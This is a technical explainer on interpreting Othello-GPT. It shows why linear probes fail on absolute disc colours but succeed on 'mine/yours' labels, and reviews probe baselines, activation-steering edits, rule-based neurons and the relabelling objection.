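Converting relative labels (mine, yours, empty) to absolute ones (black, white, empty) means multiplying by a sign for whose turn it is, and a linear probe cannot multiply two features of its input. This is why a linear probe fails on the absolute labels while a small nonlinear probe succeeds. It also explains why the linear probe still gets about 75% of squares right.

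### Colour as a product

Take one square in one position and describe it with three numbers. Let m be its relative label: +1 for mine, −1 for yours and 0 for empty. Let p be the side to move: +1 for Black and −1 for White. Let s be its absolute label: +1 for black, −1 for white and 0 for empty. Then

s = m × p.

When Black is to move, p is 1 and "mine" means black. When White is to move, p is −1, so "mine" means white and "yours" means black. An empty square is 0 either way. The table applies the formula to two discs in the opening E3, D3, C5.

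| Position | p | m on E4 | s on E4 | m on D4 | s on D4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| After Black E3 | −1 | −1 | +1 | −1 | +1 |
| After White D3 | +1 | +1 | +1 | −1 | −1 |
| After Black C5 | −1 | −1 | +1 | −1 | +1 |

All 64 squares in a position have the same p, so the absolute board equals the relative board on Black's turns and its negative on White's turns.

On occupied squares the product is an exclusive-or, the logical operation whose result depends only on whether two yes-or-no facts match. The disc is black when m and p have the same sign and white when their signs differ. There are four cases, which form the corners of a square:

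```
              p = +1 (Black to move)
                       |
            white      |      black
                       |
 m = -1 (yours) -------+------- m = +1 (mine)
                       |
            black      |      white
                       |
              p = -1 (White to move)
```

No straight line puts both black corners on one side and both white corners on the other. The reason is the same as for the two activations in the background section that agree or differ. The corners of each pair are opposites, so any weights give both pairs the same average score.

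The four corners can be divided into two groups in seven ways, and a straight line can make every division except black against white. It can separate mine from yours (a vertical line) and Black's turns from White's (a horizontal one).

### Why training on both players' turns cancels the signal

The diagram shows that a linear probe on absolute labels cannot be perfect, but such a probe might still do fairly well. The probes learned so little about colour because, in addition, m alone carries almost no information about s.

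Suppose a certain square holds a disc in 200 positions. Black is to move in 100 of them and White in the other 100. In 45 positions from each group, the disc belongs to the player about to move.

| | Mine | Yours |
|---|---|---|
| Black to move | 45 black | 55 white |
| White to move | 45 white | 55 black |

The "mine" column contains 45 black discs and 45 white ones, and the "yours" column contains 55 of each, so a classifier that receives only m is right 50% of the time. A classifier that receives only p can be right 55% of the time by answering "white" on Black's turns and "black" on White's turns. A classifier that receives both and can multiply them is always right.

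The general case takes a few lines. Write E[·] for the average over all positions. Suppose each player is to move half the time, so that E[p] = 0, and suppose m is statistically independent of p. Then

E[s] = E[m] E[p] = 0  
E[s × m] = E[m² × p] = E[m²] E[p] = 0.

Both averages are zero, so s and m are uncorrelated. The product of s and p behaves differently, because p² is always 1:

E[s × p] = E[m × p²] = E[m].

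The best linear prediction of s from m and p is therefore s ≈ E[m] × p. It gives zero weight to m, the feature that carries nearly all the information, and a small weight to p. The weight on p is nonzero only because the player about to move usually has fewer discs, since the opponent has just added one and flipped at least one. This makes E[m] slightly negative.

This calculation minimises squared error, whereas the probes minimised cross-entropy, but on occupied squares the two give the same result. With zero weight on m and the best weight on p, the slope of the cross-entropy loss with respect to the weight on m is

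E[(q − y) × m] = 0,

where q is the predicted probability of black and y is 1 for a black disc and 0 for a white one. Cross-entropy is convex (bowl-shaped) in a linear probe's weights, so a point where all the slopes are zero is the lowest point. More training data or a better optimiser would not help.

A real probe has 512 activations to work with, not two. Suppose the network stores the relative state of square i along a direction uᵢ and the side to move along a direction v. The activation vector is then

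x = m₁u₁ + m₂u₂ + … + m₆₄u₆₄ + pv + other features,

and any weighted sum of x is a weighted sum of the 64 relative labels, p and whatever else is present. The other squares do not help. For any two squares i and j, E[sᵢ × mⱼ] = E[mᵢ × mⱼ] E[p] = 0, provided that p is independent of the relative board as a whole. A linear probe could find the colour only if the network had already multiplied by p and stored the result along a direction of its own. The low scores on absolute labels are therefore informative about the network, since a linear copy of the colours would have raised them.

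Real games only approximate these assumptions. Without forfeited turns, White is to move in 30 of the 59 positions and Black in 29, and the number of discs on the board differs slightly between White's turns and Black's. The correlations are therefore small but not exactly zero.

If a probe is trained on only one player's turns, p is constant and the problem disappears. On Black's turns s = m, and on White's turns s = −m, so the colour lies along the direction of the relative label. This is why Nanda's separate probes for odd and even moves worked, and why one was close to the negative of the other. A single probe for all positions has to fit both a direction and its opposite, which roughly cancel out. Nanda calls the original labelling "a pathological example for linear probes" because the representation changes sign at every move.

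A researcher could also keep the absolute labels and multiply the activations by p. If x·u reads out m, then (px)·u = p(x·u) = m × p, so a linear probe could tell black from white. But the probe would lose any signal that does not change sign with the turn, such as a direction for "empty", which changing the labels avoids.

### Two hidden units are enough

A nonlinear probe can multiply m by p with two ReLU units:

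s = ReLU(m + p) + ReLU(−m − p) − 1.

The two ReLU terms add up to |m + p|. This is 2 when m and p have the same sign, 0 when they have opposite signs, and 1 when the square is empty, so subtracting 1 gives the absolute label in all six cases.

| Square | Side to move | m + p | ReLU(m + p) | ReLU(−m − p) | s |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mine | Black | 2 | 2 | 0 | +1 (black) |
| Yours | Black | 0 | 0 | 0 | −1 (white) |
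| Empty | Black | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 (empty) |
| Mine | White | 0 | 0 | 0 | −1 (white) |
| Yours | White | −2 | 0 | 2 | +1 (black) |
| Empty | White | −1 | 0 | 1 | 0 (empty) |

The probe also has to turn s into three scores for the softmax. It can use 2s for black, −2s for white and a constant 1 for empty. When s is +1, the scores are 2, −2 and 1, so black scores highest. When s is −1, white scores highest, and when s is 0, empty does. The four-unit probe in the earlier example had no constants, so it needed a separate pair of units for each answer.

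One hidden unit would not be enough. A ReLU's output never decreases as its input grows, so comparing that output with a threshold is equivalent to comparing its input, the weighted sum, with a threshold. This again gives a flat cut, and no flat cut separates the four corners.

If x is the vector of 512 activations, and x·u gives m for a square and x·v gives p, then the first unit has weights u + v and the second has weights −(u + v). A probe with 128 hidden units, the size that Li and colleagues used, could therefore compute the product with only two of them.

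Nanda speculated that the 2022 probes did something like this, extracting "I am playing white" and "this square has my colour" and taking the exclusive-or of the two. The derivation shows that a tiny probe can do this, but not whether training found this solution or a messier one that gives the same answers.

The probe also needs p, which should be easy to get. The network adds to each move a learned vector for its position in the game. There are at most 59 such vectors in a space of 512 dimensions, so in general some weighted sum of the coordinates gives −1 for odd positions and +1 for even ones. The probe can get p from an untrained network in the same way, but there it has no m to multiply by p. This fits the 2022 results, in which nonlinear probes did barely better than linear ones on the untrained network and far better on the trained one.

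### The same information, in a different form

Because p² = 1, multiplying both sides of s = m × p by p gives m = s × p. Knowing which side is to move is therefore enough to convert either set of labels into the other on all 64 squares.

On an occupied square in the 200-position example, m alone gives no information about the absolute label s. Together, m and p determine that label. Knowing p alone helps only slightly, because the disc counts are uneven. A linear probe can add m to p but cannot combine them in the way needed to recover the colour.

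The gap between the two linear scores therefore does not come from a difference in the amount of information. Garg cites Pimentel and colleagues (2020), who pointed out that a network's internal representation cannot carry more information about a target than the input it is computed from. In Othello the list of moves completely determines the board, so all the information is present before the first layer under either labelling. The layers change how much computation is still needed to get from the activations to the answer. A weighted sum is enough for relative labels, but absolute labels also require one multiplication, which a probe with a hidden layer can learn and a linear probe cannot perform.

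### What a forfeited turn does to odd and even counting

Researchers often work out p by counting moves, but this fails after a forfeited turn. The move list doesn't record the forfeit, so the count gives the wrong player until another forfeit.

If the count gives −p instead of p, the formula m = s × p produces −m, which swaps "mine" and "yours" on every disc. Only the empty squares keep the right label. A network with a perfect relative board would then appear to have every disc wrong.

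Nanda and colleagues in 2023 and Lee and colleagues in 2026 both describe their relative labels in terms of odd and even timesteps, which can stop matching whose turn it is after a player forfeits. A rough calculation limits how much this could have affected the 2023 scores. The best linear probe was wrong on 0.4% of squares, or about 15 of the 3,776 squares in a full game (59 positions of 64 squares each). A single late position with every disc mislabeled would produce more than 50 errors, so there can have been at most about one such position in every four games. Either forfeits rarely made the labels disagree with the network in those games, or the network's own board follows the count of moves instead of the true turn. The accuracy figure is consistent with both.

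The network mostly copes with forfeits. In Garg's test of 1,000 random games, its top prediction was legal in 58,958 of 58,992 positions (99.94%), compared with 98.67% after a forfeit. The error rate after a forfeit is more than 20 times as high, but still low for a network that has to infer the missed turn from the moves alone.

Sources disagree about whether the network must infer passes or sees them marked in its input. Nanda's post describes a vocabulary of 61 tokens, including one for passing. Li and colleagues, who trained the network, list 60, one for each playable square, and the later paper by Nanda and colleagues also gives 60. Garg reports that the input does not mark a pass. On balance, the evidence favours unmarked passes. If so, p cannot be computed from the length of the move list alone, and a probe that computes colours from the parity of the move count will get them wrong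 in positions after a pass.

### Where the failed probe's 75% comes from

The linear probe on absolute labels is right on about three quarters of the squares, but nearly all of that accuracy comes from telling empty squares from occupied ones.

Emptiness is the same under both labellings, since s is 0 exactly when m is 0, and the side to move does not affect it. The network also makes it available early. Nanda and colleagues found that a linear probe could separate empty from occupied squares with 98.9% accuracy right after the attention heads of the first layer, before that layer's MLP. Suppose, then, that a probe identifies every empty square and picks black or white at random for the others. About 47% of squares are empty over a game, so its expected score is

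0.47 + 0.53 × ½ = 0.735.

The best scores in the later studies were only slightly above this, at 75.0% for Nanda and colleagues, 75.8% for Hazineh and colleagues and 74.5% for Garg. If the probe got every empty square right, a score of 75.0% means it got the colour right on about 53% of the discs.

The uneven disc count can supply the last few points. Let L be the lead, in discs, of the player who has just moved. The opponent then places one disc and flips f others, gaining f + 1 while the first player loses f. The opponent's lead after the move is −L + 2f + 1. If the typical lead stays the same from move to move, then L = −L + 2f + 1, so

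L = f + ½.

The 59 positions of a game hold 34 discs on average. If a typical move flips two discs, the player who has just moved leads by 2.5 and owns about 18.25 of the 34, or 53.7%. A probe that recognised empty squares and answered with that player's colour everywhere else would score 0.47 + 0.53 × 0.537, which is 75.5%. One flip per move would give 74.7%, and three would give 76.2%. This is an estimate, because the lead varies during a game, but it is close to the measured scores. A linear probe can give this answer because the answer depends only on p.

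This also explains why Nanda and colleagues' linear probe scores on absolute labels jump after the first layer and then stay flat. The first layer lets a linear probe detect which squares are empty. Later layers compute who owns each disc, but they store the result as m, which a linear probe cannot convert into a colour.

The 2022 scores fit less well. The best linear probe of Li and colleagues was right on 79.6% of squares, and even their worst result on the same network, 76.9%, is higher than any later result. If the best probe got every empty square right, it got the colour right on about 62% of the discs. The disc count alone could explain that only if the player who had just moved led by nearly eight discs on average, which would take about seven flips per move.

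The network can't explain the gap, because Nanda and colleagues and Garg used the weights that Li and colleagues released. The mix of early and late positions can't explain it either, because about 47% of the squares were empty in their data too. One remaining difference in method is that Li and colleagues divided individual positions at random between training and testing, so positions from one game could fall on both sides, whereas Garg kept each game whole. Dividing positions this way can inflate a test score, but none of these studies measures whether it did so here, and the gap remains unexplained.

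On the untrained network, the linear probes were right on 71.1% to 73.3% of squares, which is about what a probe would get by telling occupied squares from empty ones almost perfectly and learning nothing about colour.

### Comparing the scores with a floor

The 73.5% figure assumes no information about colour, but the move list contains some, because who placed a disc is evidence about who owns it now. Garg's classifier from the previous section uses that evidence and ignores flips. It is one of several classifiers in a wider method for interpreting probe scores.

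The method places each probe score between two reference points. The floor is the accuracy that a classifier can reach from a stated set of simple facts about the input, without the network's activations. The ceiling is the accuracy that the full input allows, which for Othello is exactly 1, because the moves determine the board. Garg calls the distance between them the headroom, and reports the share of it that a probe recovers:

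share = (probe accuracy − floor) / (1 − floor).

A share of 1 means the probe recovers everything the simple facts leave out. A share of 0 means it does no better than the simple facts, and a negative share means it does worse.

Garg used three sets of facts, each containing the one before. The smallest has only the move number and the square's location. The next adds whether the square was among the last four moves, which player played it and how far it is from the latest move. The largest adds whether anyone has played on the square, which player did and how many moves ago. This largest set describes the board as it would look if no disc ever flipped, so the room for improvement above it comes entirely from the flips.

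Garg ran the released network on 1,000 games of random legal moves and took eight positions from each game. With 64 squares per position, this gave 512,000 rows. Garg split the data by game, using 60% of the games for fitting, 20% for choosing the type of classifier and the layer to probe, and 20% for the final test. The candidates for the floors were a linear classifier, a small neural network and gradient boosting, which combines many small decision trees. The candidates for the probes were linear classifiers and small neural networks, with a separate one for each square.

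The table shows the floors and the share of the headroom that each probe recovered.

| Facts available to the floor | Floor, absolute | Linear probe, absolute | Nonlinear probe, absolute | Floor, relative | Linear probe, relative |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Move number and square | 0.62 | 33% | 72% | 0.62 | 96% |
| Plus recent moves | 0.66 | 24% | 68% | 0.66 | 96% |
| Plus who placed each disc | 0.80 | −30% | 45% | 0.81 | 92% |

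The nonlinear probe on absolute labels had a raw accuracy of 0.89, compared with 0.74 for the linear probe on the same labels and 0.99 for the linear probe on relative labels. Measured against the weakest baseline, the linear probe on absolute labels seems to recover a third of what the move number leaves undetermined about the board, but it is less accurate than the strongest baseline.

The floor of 0.80 fits the earlier arithmetic. The classifier behind it was right on 64% of occupied squares, and 46% of the squares in this sample were empty. If it read every empty square correctly, its overall accuracy would be 0.46 + 0.54 × 0.64, or about 0.81. The linear probe on absolute labels scored 0.74 overall and got the colour right on about 53% of discs, compared with the classifier's 64%.

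The comparison slightly disadvantages the linear probe because the 0.80 floor comes from gradient boosting, which is nonlinear. Garg repeated the test with linear classifiers throughout, and the floor for absolute labels dropped to 0.76, still above the probe's 0.745. Garg also trained a linear classifier on the simple facts and the activations together. For absolute labels it scored 0.767, against 0.768 for the simple facts alone, so the activations added nothing that a linear classifier could use. For relative labels, adding the activations raised the score from 0.808 to 0.989.

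The exclusive-or also affects the floors, which involve no network. Garg's features record who placed each disc relative to the player about to move. From these features, the linear classifier predicted relative labels nearly as well as the best nonlinear one (0.80 against 0.81), but the gap was larger for absolute labels (0.76 against 0.80). To name a colour, a classifier has to combine the relative record with the side to move, which the linear one cannot do, for the same reason the probe cannot.

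The 45% for the nonlinear probe on absolute labels probably understates how much the network holds of what flips add to the board. With relative labels, the nonlinear probe in the same experiment reached 0.98, about the same as the linear one. The two nonlinear probes had the same amount of training data and used activations from neighbouring layers (5 for absolute labels and 6 for relative). The nine-point difference probably arises because the probe on absolute labels has to learn the multiplication from examples, and Garg's probes had only about 4,700 positions per square. Nanda and colleagues, with far more data, got 98.7% from a nonlinear probe on absolute labels, which would be about 93% of the gap between a floor of 0.80 and perfect accuracy. Garg accordingly treats the probe accuracies, and the shares calculated from them, as lower bounds.

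The floors are uncertain in the opposite direction, because each is the best result from a particular set of classifiers, and a stronger classifier might have done better. Garg also points out that a set of facts that included a rough approximation of flips would raise the floor and lower every share. No single floor is correct, so the method reports several. But the conclusions about the two linear probes don't depend on which floor is used, because a higher floor would put the absolute probe further below it, and the relative probe is only about one point below the ceiling.

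The unexplained 79.6% that Li and colleagues reported in 2022 as their best linear result is about equal to Garg's floor of 0.80. Even taken at face value, it is no evidence that a linear probe on absolute labels recovers the effect of flips. Garg's comparison does not test whether the network relies on anything that a probe recovers. To test that, researchers have to change the relative board inside the network and see whether the predicted moves change.

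## Does the model itself use the relative board?

A linear probe can decode the relative board accurately, but later layers might not use it. To find out, researchers edited the relative board inside the network and checked the predicted moves, as Li and colleagues had done with the absolute board in 2022.

### Changing a disc by adding a vector

Nanda tried this in March 2023, soon after he found the relative labels. He took the residual stream x after the fifth layer and measured its coordinate along u, a unit vector that separates "mine" from "yours" on one square. He then reversed the sign of that coordinate and multiplied it by a scale s:

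x′ = x − (1 + s)(x·u)u.

With s = 1 the edit reverses the coordinate, and this worked on his first attempt. Later attempts needed tuning. He varied s between 0 and 16, and in one game he got good results only by editing one layer earlier. The effect was weaker when he changed two discs at once.

The edits also left a gap between old and new legal moves. In an unedited game, the log-probability of a legal move was around −2 and that of an illegal move around −11. An edit that raises a newly legal move from −11 to −4 makes it about 1,100 times as likely, but still only about one-seventh as likely as the other legal moves. Nanda suggested several reasons, including that dropout encourages the network to develop backups and that the network spreads its computation over neighbouring layers. He called the edits the weakest part of his investigation because he had only a handful of cases.

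The formula has a weakness of its own. It rescales a coordinate that is already there, so a small coordinate produces a small edit. Nanda and colleagues replaced it with a vector of fixed direction that they added at every layer. Write w_mine, w_yours and w_empty for the three rows of the probe for one square. To give the player about to move a disc that belongs to the opponent, the edit is

x′ = x + αw_mine,

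where α sets the size. The probe's score for "mine" then rises by α(w_mine·w_mine) and its score for "yours" changes by α(w_yours·w_mine). If the two rows have similar lengths and point in different directions, "mine" gains on "yours", and a large enough α changes the probe's answer. Adding w_empty instead erases the disc. The method needs no gradient descent, unlike the edits of Li and colleagues in 2022.

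Nanda and colleagues used 1,000 positions to test whether the model uses the relative board, measuring the average number of errors as Li and colleagues had in 2022. They also tested erasing discs, which was new because Li and colleagues had only changed the colours of discs.

| Change to the board | No edit | Gradient edit with a nonlinear probe | Adding a linear direction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flip a disc | 2.72 | 0.12 | 0.10 |
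| Erase a disc | 2.73 | 0.11 | 0.02 |

Since errors come in pairs, an average of 0.10 errors means the predictions were perfect in at least 95% of positions, and an average of 0.02 means at least 99%. The two methods are practically equal on flipped discs.

Layers after the edit must combine the edited disc with the rest of the board, because the added vector's direct effect on the move scores can't account for the correct changes. The final weights are linear, so a fixed vector's direct effect on the 60 scores is the same in every position, apart from rescaling, while the correct change depends on the other discs. In the earlier example, with Black to move after E3 and D3, turning the disc on D4 black makes C4 illegal. If Black also had a disc on E6, C4 would stay legal after the same edit because it would trap the white disc on D5 along a diagonal, so no fixed shift in the scores can be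 right in both positions.

Lee and colleagues repeated the result, getting close to zero errors on 1,000 held-out positions, even when they changed several discs by adding several vectors. In each position, they tried ten sizes for each vector, from 0.25 to 2.5, in every combination. If they kept the best combination each time, as their description suggests, the result shows that some size of edit works in each position, not that one size works in all of them.

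*MetaOthello* (Chawla, Hall and Lovato, 2026) trained new networks on ordinary Othello and on games with altered rules. In one variant, only the two outermost discs of a trapped line flip. In another, trapped discs disappear, and a player may move to any square next to one of their own discs. Adding relative directions changed the predicted moves in these networks too, so the success of the edits does not depend on the particular weights that Li and colleagues released. In networks trained on two games at once, a direction from the ordinary Othello probe steered positions from the other game nearly as well as a direction from that game's own probe.

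### How many layers need editing

Nanda and colleagues found that the predictions changed only when they edited enough layers. They suggest that the residual stream still holds what earlier layers wrote, which competes with a single edit, or that the network may compensate for the edit, as researchers have observed in language models. Chawla and colleagues also edit all eight layers. They note that this may be a stronger intervention than necessary and that it is still unclear how much the network compensates.

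Baldwin showed that intervening at one layer can be enough if the vector is the right size. In one example, he flipped two discs after the fourth layer. The model stopped predicting the moves this made illegal and gave the newly legal moves the same probability as the other legal ones. He could also put a disc on an empty square, which creates a mismatch between the board and the move list that never occurs in the training data.

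Baldwin also found edits that changed more than he intended. When he turned the disc on A1 from white to black, the legal moves should have stayed the same, but the probability of B4 fell. The probe showed that B2 had also turned black, because the directions for the two squares overlap. The predicted moves matched the board that the probe now read, which is further evidence that the moves follow the internal board.

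He then replaced the whole board at once. The probe is a matrix that turns 512 activations into 192 scores. Its pseudo-inverse, the closest thing to an inverse for a matrix that is not square, turns 192 desired scores back into 512 activations. Baldwin chose the scores for a position from another game and overwrote the residual stream at the latest move with the resulting activations. These contain only what the probe's 192 rows can express, so the edit erased everything else in the original vector. The network still separated legal from illegal moves on the substituted board, though less cleanly than in normal play.

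Over about 28,000 such replacements, the probability of illegal moves was lowest when Baldwin edited after the fourth or fifth layer, although his probe was most accurate after the sixth. After an early replacement, the board mostly reverted to the real one because attention heads kept bringing in the real moves. After a late replacement, the vector lacked other information the network needs to predict moves. So the layer where a probe is most accurate is not necessarily the layer where the network uses the feature.

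Baldwin also edited the network's representation of which player moves next, using a probe he had trained to more than 99% accuracy. If the network works out ownership relative to that player, reversing the probe's direction early on should swap "mine" and "yours" across the board. When he reversed it at the first layer, the later layers built a board with the owners mostly swapped, and the predicted moves were nearly all those of the other player, plus two illegal ones. When he waited until after the third layer, the later layers still partly rebuilt the board.

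### Attention heads that follow one player

The parts of the network that build the board also treat moves in relative terms. Nanda and colleagues found attention heads that attend only to the moves of the player about to move, or only to the opponent's, so they alternate between odd and even positions each turn. Hazineh and colleagues sorted the heads in their own network the same way. Every head in the third and fourth layers fell into one of these two groups. About seven in eight did in the fifth and sixth layers, and only about a quarter in the last two.

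An attention head can do this because it multiplies. The score that decides how much move i attends to an earlier move j is

score(i, j) = (Qx_i)·(Kx_j),

where Q and K are tables of learned weights. Suppose Qx_i contains a number c_i that is +1 if Black made move i and −1 if White did, and Kx_j contains −c_j. The score then includes −c_i × c_j, which is high when different players made the two moves. This is the same kind of product that a linear probe could not compute for black and white.

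*Dictionary Learning Improves Patch-Free Circuit Discovery in Mechanistic Interpretability* (2024) found these ingredients in a second-layer attention head that attends to the other player's moves. It used dictionary learning, which breaks activations into a large set of features, few of which are active at a time. The strongest contributions to one attention score came from features that mark the current move as Black's and the earlier one as White's, and from the learned vectors for the two moves' positions in the game.

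Nanda and colleagues traced the "empty" direction back to attention as well. Using only the weights, they computed what first-layer heads write into the residual stream when a given square has been played, and compared it with the probe's "empty" direction for that square. The cosine similarity, which is 1 for vectors that point the same way and −1 for opposite ones, averaged −0.862 over the 60 playable squares. The "empty" direction is close to the reverse of the signal that somebody has played on the square.

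### A direction for discs that have just flipped

Nanda and colleagues also trained a linear probe to detect which discs the latest move had flipped. Most squares don't flip on a given move, so a probe could be highly accurate by always predicting "not flipped". They therefore reported the F1 score, which is high only if the probe finds most of the flipped discs and mislabels few others as flipped. The score rose from 74.8 at the shallowest depth to 97.1 at depth 5.

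To test whether the network uses this direction, they picked a disc that the latest move had flipped and subtracted the "flipped" vector for its square. This edit cut the average number of errors from 1.686 to 0.486, or by about 71%. Adding the "mine", "yours" or "empty" vectors removed 96% or more.

The result is harder to interpret than the edits to the board itself. A disc that has just flipped is always "yours" to the next player, so a probe for flipped discs can pick up part of the "yours" direction. If it did, subtracting its vector also directly changed the disc's encoded owner, which might explain some of the effect. Nanda and colleagues regard the "flipped" direction as a clue to how the network computes the board state.

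### Neurons that follow rules about mine and yours

Neurons in the later layers use the same relative labels. A neuron's input weights form a vector of 512 numbers, which researchers can compare with the probe's directions. Nanda did this for neuron 1393, the neuron that had led him to the relative labels. Its weights correspond to "C1 is empty, D2 is theirs and E3 is mine", the same diagonal pattern he had found in the positions where it was most active.

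*Automatically Finding Rule-Based Neurons in OthelloGPT* did this kind of analysis for whole layers with decision trees, which predict a number from the answers to a short series of yes-or-no questions. Each tree could use up to four questions about the relative state of each square, the latest move and the discs it flipped. In the sixth layer, the trees explained more than 70% of the variation in activity for 913 of the 2,048 neurons. The paper also describes a neuron that earlier researchers had found in the second layer. When a player has just moved to A4, and B4 and C4 are occupied, the neuron pushes B4, C4 and D4 towards "theirs". This rule is approximate because the neuron checks only whether B4 and C4 hold discs, while the move traps those discs only if they belong to the other player.

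To check that the neurons do what the trees describe, the researchers chose two lines for each playable square that could make a move there legal, such as a diagonal and a row. They set the neurons that matched one line to zero, then compared positions where only that line made the move legal with positions where only the other line did.

| Effect of switching off the neurons | Matching line | Other line |
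|---|---|---|
| Average drop in the square's probability | 0.057 | 0.031 |
| Positions where the square lost over 99% of its probability | 5.8% | 1.5% |
| The same, without the 12 playable squares in the central 4×4 area | 7.7% | 0.76% |

The neurons affect the moves that their rules describe, but other parts of the network clearly contribute to those moves too. Even away from the centre, the probability fell below a tenth of its original value in only about a third of the matching positions. Legal-move accuracy fell only from nearly 100% to 99.4%. The study concludes that the network has other mechanisms that the trees miss.

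The trees are weaker evidence than the edits that the network uses relative labels rather than absolute ones. The researchers supplied the relative labels, and a tree with absolute labels could express the same rules by first splitting on whose turn it is. In the edits, the same "mine" vector has to mean a black disc on Black's turns and a white disc on White's.

### Is there a second copy of the board?

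An edit can change the moves even if the network keeps another record of the board elsewhere. *Automatically Finding Rule-Based Neurons in OthelloGPT* tested for such a record. A probe's softmax depends only on the differences between its three scores for a square, so two directions in the activations determine its answer. The researchers deleted the part of the activations after the sixth layer that lay along those directions, then trained a new linear probe on the rest. Accuracy fell from 99.4% to 33%, which they call as good as random, and they conclude that the representation is unique.

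A trained probe that had lost all information about the board could still have reached about 47% accuracy by always answering "empty", compared with a third for guessing at random among the three labels.

One possible explanation is that the 33% is an average over the three labels, weighted equally. A probe that always gives one answer would then score exactly a third. The study does not mention any balancing, though, and even with balanced scoring, a probe that knew only the move number could do better. It could answer "empty" in the first half of the game and "yours" in the second. If a square is equally likely to fill at any point, it would be right on three quarters of the empty cases, three quarters of the "yours" cases and none of the "mine" cases, an average of 50%. To score 33%, the new probe would have to miss the move number too. Its training may also have failed. Nanda and colleagues'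 probes on an untrained network had similarly low scores, 34% to 37%, so such scores may depend more on how the probes were trained than on the activations.

The large drop still suggests that the two directions carried most of what a linear probe can use. It does not show that the network has only one copy. Suppose it stores a disc's owner m twice, as a = m and b = m. Training treats a and b identically, so a probe that starts with zero weights ends up reading a + b. Removing the component along that direction replaces both values with half their difference:

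a′ = (a − b)/2 = 0  
b′ = (b − a)/2 = 0.

The new probe finds nothing, although there were two copies, because the original probe had combined them. The test can reveal a copy that the original probe did not use, but not how many copies that probe did use. A linear probe would also miss a copy stored in a nonlinear code. The test measured only what a probe could recover, not how the removal affected the network's moves.

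### Boards that can be read but not used

Hazineh and colleagues found networks and layers in which the board is easy to decode but editing it makes no difference. They took two games that were identical up to a certain move and then continued with different legal moves. They ran the network on one game and edited its activations after a single layer so that the probe decoded the other game's board. They then measured the cosine similarity between the resulting move scores and those from the other game, averaged over 50 games.

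In the full eight-layer network, the edits worked best in the middle layers. After either of the last two layers they had no effect, although the probe there was 99.5% accurate. By that point, the network has mostly finished using the board to compute its prediction. Nanda and colleagues applied the final weights to the residual stream after each layer, skipping the remaining layers. The top prediction was illegal 7.9% of the time after the fourth layer, 1.5% after the sixth and 0.4% after the seventh.

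The one-layer network's board is linearly readable, but editing it did not steer the network's moves at all. The edit is made where the probe reads, after the only layer, so only the final weights follow it. Those weights can only add up contributions from separate squares, while a move's legality depends on combinations of squares. The edit could therefore hardly have worked, even if the layer had used some form of the board internally. The experiment does show that a probe can read the board accurately from a network that doesn't use that board afterwards. Edits did steer a network with four layers and a single attention head, about as well as they steered the full network.

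### Late in the game

If the network always computed legal moves from the finished board, it would complete the board before it found the moves. Nanda and colleagues checked this by finding the earliest layer at which the probe read all 64 squares correctly, and the earliest at which applying the final weights to it gave all the legal moves. From about move 30, the network sometimes found the correct moves before it completed the board, and this happened more often as the game went on.

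The trend was similar when only 90% of the squares had to be correct, and when only the squares that make the legal moves possible had to be, so a strict standard for the board does not explain the result. The paper suggests that simpler rules work late in the game, when few squares are empty and each is more likely to be legal. The network might, for example, combine "this square is empty" with a rough indication of what surrounds it.

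Yet the board still affects the model's predictions at this stage. When Nanda and colleagues repeated their edits on 1,000 positions after move 30, the average error was 0.112, compared with 1.988 without an edit. They propose that the network has several circuits for predicting moves, or that early layers make a rough prediction that later layers refine using the board.

Hazineh and colleagues found that edits had less effect late in the game, and they suspect that the network then relies on surface statistics. This may not conflict with the result from Nanda and colleagues, who edited every layer. Hazineh and colleagues edited one layer at a time, which leaves a shortcut in the earlier layers untouched. The measures also differ, since cosine similarity compares all the move scores and the error count depends only on which moves score highest.

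## Is the relative board the model's own description, or one that people chose?

The edits show that the directions labelled "mine" and "yours" affect which moves Othello-GPT predicts. But people chose those labels, after linear probes for black and white had failed. On this evidence, the viewpoint of the player to move comes from the network, while the division of the board into 64 squares with three states each comes more from the researchers.

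### The relabelling objection

For any direction w in the space of 512 activations, a linear probe can determine whether the weighted sum w·x is positive, because that test is itself a linear probe. A researcher can then give the result a name. Similarly, suppose a network stores a quantity y only in the nonlinear form h(y). A researcher who fails to find y with a linear probe can define a new quantity z = h(y), probe for z, and report a linear representation. This moves the nonlinear step into the definition of the label without changing the network. In Othello, that step is multiplying each square's color by the side to move.

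If researchers may respond to every failed probe by changing the labels, as they did here, no test can count against the linear representation hypothesis, because a failure would only mean that nobody has found the right labels yet.

Nanda and colleagues raised the problem in their own paper, as the danger of "projecting our preconceptions", and illustrated it with an example that they credit to Wattenberg. Newton's law gives the gravitational force between two masses as

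F = G × M₁ × M₂ / r²,

where r is the distance between them and G is a constant. Imagine a network that models the physical world perfectly and has a neuron whose value is r². This could be a nonlinear representation of distance, or a linear representation of squared distance, which is the quantity the law uses. They conclude that what counts as a natural feature may depend on the observer.

The choice of name matters less for gravity than for Othello. At distances 1, 2 and 3 the neuron's values are 1, 4 and 9, and the best linear fit to them estimates the distances as 1.10, 1.84 and 3.06. A linear probe can also tell without error whether the distance exceeds a threshold, since r is greater than 2 exactly when r² is greater than 4. In Othello, you can infer almost nothing about a square's absolute label s from its relative label m unless you also know the side to move, p. A network that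 stores m and p as directions therefore differs from one that stores s and p, whatever names people use. Linear probes recover m but not s from the first network, and s but not m from the second.

The objection is also limited, because although people can name any linear readout, very few of the properties they could name have one. A standard counting theorem quantifies this for points in general position. In 512 dimensions, flat cuts through the origin can produce half of all two-way labellings of 1,024 points. For 10,000 points they can produce fewer than one labelling in 10^2,000, even if the cut is allowed to mislabel 0.4% of them. Nanda and colleagues tested their probes on 1,000 whole games, so an arbitrary set of labels would have had virtually no chance of passing.

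Relative labels might improve a probe's accuracy because they are easier to predict. Garg compared the linear probe with a linear classifier that used only simple facts about the moves. Switching to relative labels raised the probe's accuracy by 24 points and the classifier's by 4. Relative labels are therefore slightly easier to guess from the moves, but this explains only a small part of the probe's gain.

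### What supports the relative labels

The rules of Othello supply a reason for the network to prefer relative labels. Write L(s, p) for the set of legal moves on an absolute board s when the side to move is p. If every disc changes colour and the turn passes to the other player, the legal moves stay the same:

L(−s, −p) = L(s, p).

On Black's turns p is 1, so m = s and L(s, p) = L(m, 1). On White's turns p is −1, so m = −s, and the symmetry gives L(s, −1) = L(−s, 1) = L(m, 1). The legal moves therefore depend on m alone. The neuron that led Nanda to the relative labels needs one pattern to detect a legal move at C1, whereas with absolute labels it would need one for Black's turns and another for White's.

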